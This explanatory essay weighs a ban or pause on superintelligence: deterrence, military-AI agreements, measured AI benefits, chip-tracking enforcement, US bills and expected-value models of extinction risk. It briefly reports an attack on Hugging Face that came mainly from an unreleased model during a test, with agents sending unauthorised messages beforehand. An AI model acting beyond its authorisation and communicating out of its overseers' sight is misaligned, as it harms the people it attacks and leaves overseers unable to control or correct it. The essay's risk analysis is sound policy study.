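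Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race for superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their plan. They propose a clearer warning line, the point at which AIs do AI research entirely on their own, and expect superintelligence to follow months or years later. They also note that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

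This reply answers the complaint about vague limits better than the complaint about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became hard to sabotage by cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Companies are now under pressure to protect their models from theft and hacking, and the better security that results could make this form of deterrence more dangerous.

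Both sides can cite history. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But neither target could respond with nuclear weapons, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. No country is known to have attacked another's AI project to prevent superintelligence. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees the race that way, though Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is close to the first step of the argument. Such an attack is plausible, but the critics have the better case that it shouldn't be treated as likely.

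### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

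No written statement after the talks included the agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Two years earlier, the White House had put a narrower commitment in writing, saying that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

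Bessent's wording would rule out an AI that launched a major attack by itself. It does not define "major", so it may not cover the small clashes that could start a flash war. A leader could also still approve whatever a model recommends, and the war games are most directly relevant to that danger. Nor would the wording stop people in either country from deciding for themselves to attack the other's data centres.

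## What would a ban give up, and would it make people safer?

Researchers have measured benefits only from existing AI systems, which most proposed bans would leave in use. A ban would mainly postpone benefits from future systems, which nobody can measure yet. Whether a ban would make people safer depends largely on who joins. If the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months. An agreement that included China could last much longer, but it would become harder to enforce as the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell.

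### Benefits that researchers have measured

Self-driving cars provide some of the clearest figures. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer.

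Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that Americans don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. But Waymo's advantage ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and the comparison excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped. The figures are strong evidence that these cars prevent injuries where they now operate, but much weaker evidence about their safety on country roads or in snow.

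AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. A paper in Nature in August 2026 found that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were as much as 30% more accurate than the official American ones, though its forecasts of their strength were only equally accurate. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

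An extra day gives people more time to evacuate, but these sources don't estimate how many lives it has saved. Forecasters still have to decide which model to trust, because a single model's prediction can change a lot from one run to the next.

The main evidence that AI helps science comes from scientists' own reports. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) points out that the 637 scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would leave less than five and a quarter hours for someone who saved seven. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which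 sells AI. The survey is decent evidence that scientists find AI useful, but it did not measure how many more discoveries they make.

#### The medical trials

Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can assign patients at random. A Swedish trial divided 105,934 women between ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, and screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the trial's final report in The Lancet, found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no increase in false alarms. Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody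 knows yet how many lives the earlier detection will save.

Chatbots have done less well as advisers to clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with a language model wrote better notes and treatment plans, for about four cents a patient. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have the model. After adjusting for differences between clinics and staff, the researchers estimated that the model's effect on the odds of failure was between a 45% reduction and an 8% increase. The model seemed safe, and any benefit to patients was probably modest.

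There are also signs that doctors can lose skills when they rely on AI. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors doing bowel examinations without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they got used to the technology and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of two randomly chosen groups, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

### The cures people hope for

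The benefits that critics most fear losing are much larger. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) suggests that AI more capable than Nobel laureates could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, defeat most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) claims that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

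Many scientists share some of this optimism. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), 98% of the academics surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they already used ChatGPT, and its maker, OpenAI, carried out the study.

AI's success in mathematics makes such hopes more plausible than they were in 2024, but Hall found no similar speedup in drug discovery. Amodei wrote of years rather than weeks because experiments and trials take time.

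These cures and an AI takeover are both uncertain because they depend on machines far more capable than today's. A critic who dismisses extinction as speculation therefore can't count the end of cancer as a known loss from a ban. But if campaigners who think superintelligence is close are right about its abilities, a ban could delay treatments that would have saved people now living.

### What each proposal would take away

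The proposals differ greatly in what they would give up.

| Proposal | AI already in use | The next general models | Benefits that need superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Stays | Allowed, up to a limit | Postponed until the ban ends |
| Pause in frontier training | Stays | Delayed | Delayed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stays, on monitored chips | Mostly stopped, perhaps for decades | Postponed, perhaps for decades |
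| Halt to new data centres | Stays, but its use can't grow as fast | Slowed | Slowed |

MIRI's proposed treaty is the most detailed of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Programs that read breast scans generally need far less computing power to train, so doctors would keep them and developers could probably improve them.

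Unlike the other superintelligence bans, the Sanders-Casar bill could cover current frontier models through its list of forbidden traits. If it did, scientists might lose some tools that now save them time.

A halt to new data centres would restrict how much people can use AI as well as how capable it becomes. Existing centres would keep running, but if demand kept growing, companies would have to raise prices or ration access. Hospitals might then compete with advertising agencies for computing power. The halt would also have some benefits unrelated to catastrophe, such as less burning of natural gas, which eNCA reports is set to supply much of the power for planned American data centres.

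The cost of delay depends on how much good the missing AI would have done. About 60 million people die each year. If AI that nobody has built yet could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay in its benefits would cost

0.01 × 60,000,000 = 600,000 lives

The 1% is only an assumption, but it illustrates how much a long ban would give up even if the medical benefit were modest. But a year's pause in training might delay the benefits by less than a year. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Laboratories could test those hypotheses during a pause, and hospitals could adopt existing tools.

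### Could a pause become permanent?

Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, said in a 2023 interview that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence" and that alarm could act "like a big wrecking ball". The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presents this as an about-face, but it also reports that Bostrom still thought people were slightly too unconcerned about AI. He thought a lasting ban was unlikely, though more likely than before, and feared that the world might decide to wait a thousand years.

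Critics often point to nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began to close its reactors early and burned more coal and gas to replace them. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing dirtier fuels. Countries that built fewer reactors gave up some of that protection, though high construction costs, and not only public fear, held nuclear power back.

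This is good evidence that caution can kill people, and that the public barely notices because nobody can name the victims. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the nuclear danger that people overestimated was limited. A reactor accident can kill thousands of people and leave a region uninhabitable, but it can't end the species.

Campaigners reply that governments can lift a pause, but nobody can reverse extinction. That is a strong argument for a short pause but a weaker one for an open-ended pause. Lifting a pause does not help people who died waiting for a treatment it delayed, and temporary restrictions can become entrenched. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and has not opened another since.

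Some research pauses have ended. In July 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on precautions and let most of the work resume. Their question was narrow, and they had a meeting planned to settle it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets no date for deciding whether scientists and the public have accepted superintelligence. Anyone who wants a ban that can be lifted in practice should say who would decide and what evidence would be enough.

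### Can inspectors find the chips?

A ban reduces the danger only if people obey it. Most treaty proposals focus on the specialised chips that train large models, because chips are easier to track than ideas. Very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need.

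*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones from the factory and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically feasible. If monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to a building, and governments could stop production at the few factories involved. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about the danger of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard that search would be.

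The research group Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but traced only 15% to specific buildings. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look much like other buildings.

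A hidden data centre just below that size could break MIRI's limit quickly. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in

10^24 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen chips would need about five years for the same work. But a treaty with that limit can't rely on satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, recommends tracking the chips themselves because rogue data centres are so hard to detect. Scher and colleagues would add reports from owners, surprise inspections, records of electricity use and protection for whistleblowers.

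Better algorithms make a ban harder to enforce every year, because they let developers get the same abilities from fewer chips. MIRI proposes restricting research on such algorithms too. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, since governments would have to question researchers and forbid work on some ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think an uncontrolled race would be worse, including in its risk of authoritarian abuse.

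The surveillance could go much further if dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers. In 2019 Bostrom described a society where everyone wears cameras around their neck to stop any one person from destroying civilisation. He offered it as an extreme case, but it shows why a ban that is tolerable while AI needs huge data centres might later become intolerable.

### What if China carries on?

Opponents of a ban often say that if America stops, China will win. This is a strong objection to a ban by America alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. After that, the most advanced AI would come from a country the ban did not cover. Trump's figure for the American lead, about a year, would not change this conclusion much.

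The objection is weaker against an agreement that includes China, which is what MIRI and most other supporters of a lasting ban want. China's leaders would also lose if an AI escaped control. A freeze would deprive the United States of its lead, which MIRI counts as one of the agreement's drawbacks for America but which gives China a reason to sign.

Countries would still be tempted to cheat, because one that secretly continued while its rival stopped could gain an advantage it would never have had in an open race. The temptation is greatest for a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence, and such a government is also the least likely to be frightened into complying. The draft treaty tries to deal with this by letting American and Chinese intelligence agencies check each other's compliance independently. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, and as a last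 resort members would disrupt a forbidden project. That might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power it would carry the same danger of escalation as any other plan to sabotage a rival's data centres.

An agreement between only the two largest AI powers would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues think another country's developers would catch up within a couple of years, so the rest of the world would have to join or be stopped. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The vague oral understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November falls far short of an agreement to let each other's inspectors into data centres.

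### Old models, sudden jumps and secret laboratories

A ban can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and MIRI's treaty would leave existing AI in use. The treaty would therefore probably do little about most of the harm AI causes now. Its benefit would come from preventing more dangerous models later.

Critics also fear what would happen when a pause ended. Suppose that the computing power behind the largest models normally grows fourfold each year, and that factories keep making chips at the same pace during a three-year pause. The first model afterwards could then use

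4^3 = 64 times

as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, the world would have reached that level in three smaller steps and could have learned from the failures at each. This matters most to people who, like Barnett and his colleagues, expect trial and error to keep AI safe.

Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and raising the permitted size of models in stages. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. The jump might also be smaller than 64-fold, because investors would buy fewer chips if companies could not use them to train larger models.

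A third worry is that a ban could push some AI development into secrecy. Today the leading companies publish safety reports and let some outsiders test their models, though often on terms the companies set. A secret project would do neither, and its staff might cut corners to finish before anyone found them. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, who might reveal such a project. A secret project would also have fewer chips, less money and fewer people to hire from, so it would probably make slower progress. A ban could therefore greatly reduce the number of dangerous projects but make the remaining ones riskier. The net effect would depend on how well governments can detect secret projects.

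### A ban that held and a ban that failed

Governments have enforced some global prohibitions well. The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer eventually ended nearly all production of CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions fell again. The cheating was profitable, but it left evidence in the air that other countries could collect without permission.

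The ban on biological weapons failed for decades in one of the countries that helped create it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Part of it operated as a civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and many of the buildings and much of the equipment could be used to make either vaccines or weapons.

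AI has more in common with biological weapons than with CFCs. A training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, a hospital and a forbidden project can use the same chips, and a superintelligence would be worth far more to a government than a cheap refrigerant. CFC makers also had substitutes to sell. But an AI project on the present scale needs parts that only a handful of foreign companies can make, which the Soviet biological weapons programme did not. An AI treaty therefore has a better chance than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had, if it includes inspections from the beginning and starts before chips are easy to make in secret.

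### Milder measures before Congress

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that researchers should keep working on alignment but that more urgent harms should come first. It relied on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is out of date, and so is much of the case for delaying action on existential risks, but the advice to fund alignment research still holds.

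American lawmakers have proposed several measures between waiting and a ban. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.
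- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a form of licensing. Developers would need approval before they released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

These measures would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a ban, since useful models that passed their tests could be sold. They would also be easier to reverse. But they would protect people only if the tests could detect dangerous models, and researchers do not yet have tests they can fully trust.

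The timing of the checks matters too, because a rule that required approval only before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model during a test. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance, because they could have noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in the weeks before. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

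AI companies want something weaker. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill also would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Imminent danger is hard to prove for a kind of harm that has never happened, and by the time officials could prove it, they might have little time left to act.

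None of these bills would bind a laboratory in China, so they share the main weakness of an American ban, though they would give up much less. They could still make a later treaty easier. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty built in stages, and inspectors who had already learned to test models and monitor AI companies at home would be better prepared to do it abroad.

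## How should a small chance of disaster be weighed against large benefits?

A small chance of extinction can justify giving up large benefits, but the chance required depends on what one counts. If only the lives of people alive today matter, a ten-year delay to superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a threshold that lies between about 0.1 and 4 percentage points. In economic models of the same choice, the acceptable risk ranges from under 2% to over 90%, mainly because the models use different values for higher incomes and longer lives.

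### A break-even calculation

About 8.3 billion people are alive. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cost 10 million lives, because cures would arrive later. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

10,000,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

If AI would have prevented 300 million deaths during the delay, the figure is about 3.6 points. Roughly 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate, and nobody knows whether the share AI would have prevented is closer to one in 60, as the lower estimate implies, or to nearly half, as the higher one does.

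A delay may also fail. If it has only a one-in-five chance of working and leads to the same number of deaths either way, it must reduce the risk five times as much when it works, or by about 0.6 and 18 points. This slightly understates the case for a ban, because if another country built the AI anyway, the cures would probably arrive sooner too and fewer people would die waiting for them.

The size of the risk limits how many lives a ban can save. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, a delay that was certain to work but led to 10 million deaths would have to remove about a third of the danger to save as many lives as it lost. With a one-in-five chance of working, it would lose more lives than it saved on average, even if success removed all the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the same unreliable delay would need to remove only 6% of the danger when it worked. But if it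 led to 300 million deaths, it would still lose more lives than it saved on average, however much danger it removed. The reduction must also last, because postponing an unchanged danger gives everyone ten more years but does not save them.

The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, and this favours building AI. It also ignores how superintelligence might greatly improve the quality of life, an omission that favours delay. Finally, it leaves out disasters short of extinction, including a permanent loss of control that killed nobody. If the delay also cut by one percentage point the chance of an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, it would save another 8.3 million expected lives.

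### How much risk is wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied what a society should risk for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might kill them all. His model uses five quantities:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person with AI, which he sets at 10%.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction, for which he tries 1% and 2%. He calls these values "completely made up".
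- c is consumption per person, which starts at 1.
- v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because policymakers' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000.
- γ describes how fast extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling an income always adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, even infinite income brings only a limited amount.

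One more year of AI brings growth of g and costs δ × v(c), so society should continue until v(c) reaches g/δ. If δ is 1%, that ratio is 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and if γ is 1, then v(c) = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when

c = e^4 ≈ 55

Consumption would then have grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33

In this version, where γ is 1 and δ is 1%, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 instead, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If γ stays at 1 but δ, which is an invented number, doubles to 2%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below v(c)'s starting value of 6, so society should never start.

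Jones also considers a risk that people take only once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite. In two columns, AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
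| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Economists usually put γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value, above 1. If it is 2 or more, campaigners can fairly say that no amount of wealth is worth a 10% chance of extinction. Critics have a much better argument if they point to medical cures, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does.

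Giving more weight to future generations does not always favour caution either. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no cures, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI does, because every later generation lives longer too. The increase depends on assuming that humanity would never find those cures without AI, which is hard to believe over centuries. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds the option of pausing to Jones's model, and after a 2025 correction to the code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

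#### How much to spend on safety

Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what reducing the danger is worth. It counts only people now alive. The rule for the best level of spending is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, and δ is now the chance of extinction over the whole period, not per year. V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years' worth of consumption in the United States. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is

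0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

so society should spend about 1.8% of its income. Jones's full model assumes that spending is more effective and gives 15.8% in its main case. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions the average was 8.1%, but a third of them gave zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With Jones's main assumptions, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk for the decade is below roughly 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100, so they could reasonably reject his conclusion.

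For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. The weakest number in Jones's calculation is η, because nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys. But the paper gives good reason to take even a 1% risk seriously, without counting people who have yet to be born. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, whereas one prominent argument based on the interests of future generations would demand such extreme sacrifices that no democracy could use it as a guide.

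### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The disease is mostly old age. The paper counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

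(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The table gives the best waiting times, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

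| Assumption | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year adds less to a long life | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The first row is easy to check. In the model, one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies in each year of waiting. If a year's research cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. That gain only offsets the deaths, so a long wait is not worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, so waiting is well worthwhile.

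But the assumed death rate is more than three times too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that only about 0.75% of people die each year. At that rate, someone who started with a 20% risk should wait until it had fallen to about 7%, which would take about ten years instead of eight months. Accounting for the aging of today's population would shorten the wait somewhat. The constant death rate Bostrom chose for simplicity makes haste look much better than it should.

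Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this plan because it came mainly from an unreleased model during a test, which suggests that a finished system may be dangerous even during the pause.

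One version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while another calls it only "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, since the result depends on a 35-fold increase in lifespan that nobody has shown to be possible. Bostrom also says that his models do not by themselves support any policy, but the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this disclaimer is not enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper sets aside future generations, people's consent, and most of what people care about besides their own welfare. A defender of the paper replied in a forum discussion that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true of governments, but many parents care about future generations at least enough to want their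 grandchildren to have children.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a few percent chance of disaster could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is a reason for concern if a few elderly billionaires make the decision.

### Three rules for rare disasters

The calculations so far multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which economists call expected value. Two well-known alternatives give more weight to the worst outcomes.

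In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that governments should take special care over potential catastrophes even when nobody can reliably estimate their probability. In some cases, he thinks they should use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He does not apply this to every frightening scenario, and he wants governments to consider what the precautions cost.

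In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman examined "fat tails", in which the probability of a loss shrinks slowly as the loss gets bigger. For example, if the probability falls only fivefold each time the loss grows tenfold, each step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the climate could produce this result if economists treat the loss of nearly all income as infinitely bad. In that case, society should pay almost anything to reduce the danger. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could badly understate such risks.

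#### Pascal's mugging

In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it makes the deal worthwhile. Pascal decides by expected value, so he has to hand over the wallet. Anyone can exploit a person who reasons this way by promising a large enough reward.

Arguments about extinction can have the same fault. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including 10^16 possible future people, a figure from Bostrom's earlier work, raises the expected toll to 10 billion. With larger estimates of the future population, even a 10^−30 chance of extinction outweighs everything else, and by that reasoning nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström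 takes the 8,000 seriously but does not think the calculation alone can settle the matter.

Expected value reasoning can avoid Pascal's mugging if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Counting only people alive today sets that limit at 8.3 billion lives. Such a limit doesn't protect maximin, which ignores probability, so Sunstein's rule needs a minimum level of evidence before a danger qualifies. Weitzman's result is the most vulnerable, because the expected loss is infinite until someone chooses a limit, and the answer then depends on the limit chosen. Jones avoids the problem by giving death a value of zero instead of minus infinity.

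The usual case against superintelligence does not rely on Pascalian reasoning, in which enormous stakes outweigh a tiny probability. Most researchers who answer surveys put the chance of extinction or something comparable at a few percent or more, and people insure their houses against dangers much less likely than 1%. The objection to Pascalian reasoning does apply to someone who says that one chance in a trillion would justify a ban because trillions of people might live in the future.

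#### Does precaution also forbid the ban?

Sunstein mainly objects that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions. A ban on AI could itself lead to catastrophe. An engineered disease might kill billions whom a superintelligence could have saved, or the agency enforcing the ban might grow into a worldwide dictatorship. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security could push research into military projects.

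Maximin can't settle whether to ban AI, because extinction is possible either way. Weitzman's reasoning could assign an infinite loss to both options. Expected value is more useful because it compares the size of the risks. If a ban cuts the risk of extinction from AI by 2 percentage points but raises the risk from other causes by half a point, the total risk falls by 1.5 points. Those numbers would be guesses, but people can debate them. Sunstein's rule is most useful when a precaution costs little and is unlikely to cause a disaster itself. Testing models before release fits that description much better than a worldwide ban does.

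### When other dangers are high

Many people who fear AI also fear nuclear war and engineered diseases. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that such pessimism weakens the case for sacrificing a lot to protect future generations, because preventing one disaster achieves less if another is likely to wipe out humanity anyway.

Suppose that the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive

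(1 − r) / r

more centuries, or four if r is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries. That is 5 years if r is 20%, but 50 years if r is 2%. Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century in either case, which is valuable but nothing like the trillions of lives in some arguments.

The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. If the risk fell to almost nothing after this century, surviving the century would be enormously valuable. Thorstad answers that people need a good reason to expect such a large and lasting drop. One possible reason is that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else, but that is an argument for building one eventually. Thorstad's point hardly affects the break-even calculation, because it counts only people alive today, most of whom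 will probably escape the other dangers.

### Waiting to learn more

An irreversible decision is worth delaying if better information is coming. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that societies may do best to adopt a powerful technology slowly if some of the damage would be permanent.

If a superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year-long test that revealed half of the fatal cases in time to stop them would save 415 million expected lives. Even if the AI would have prevented every death on Earth during that year, the delay would lead to only about 62 million deaths. If the risk were 0.38%, the test would save about 16 million expected lives, so it would be worth the delay only if the AI would have prevented less than about a quarter of that year's deaths.

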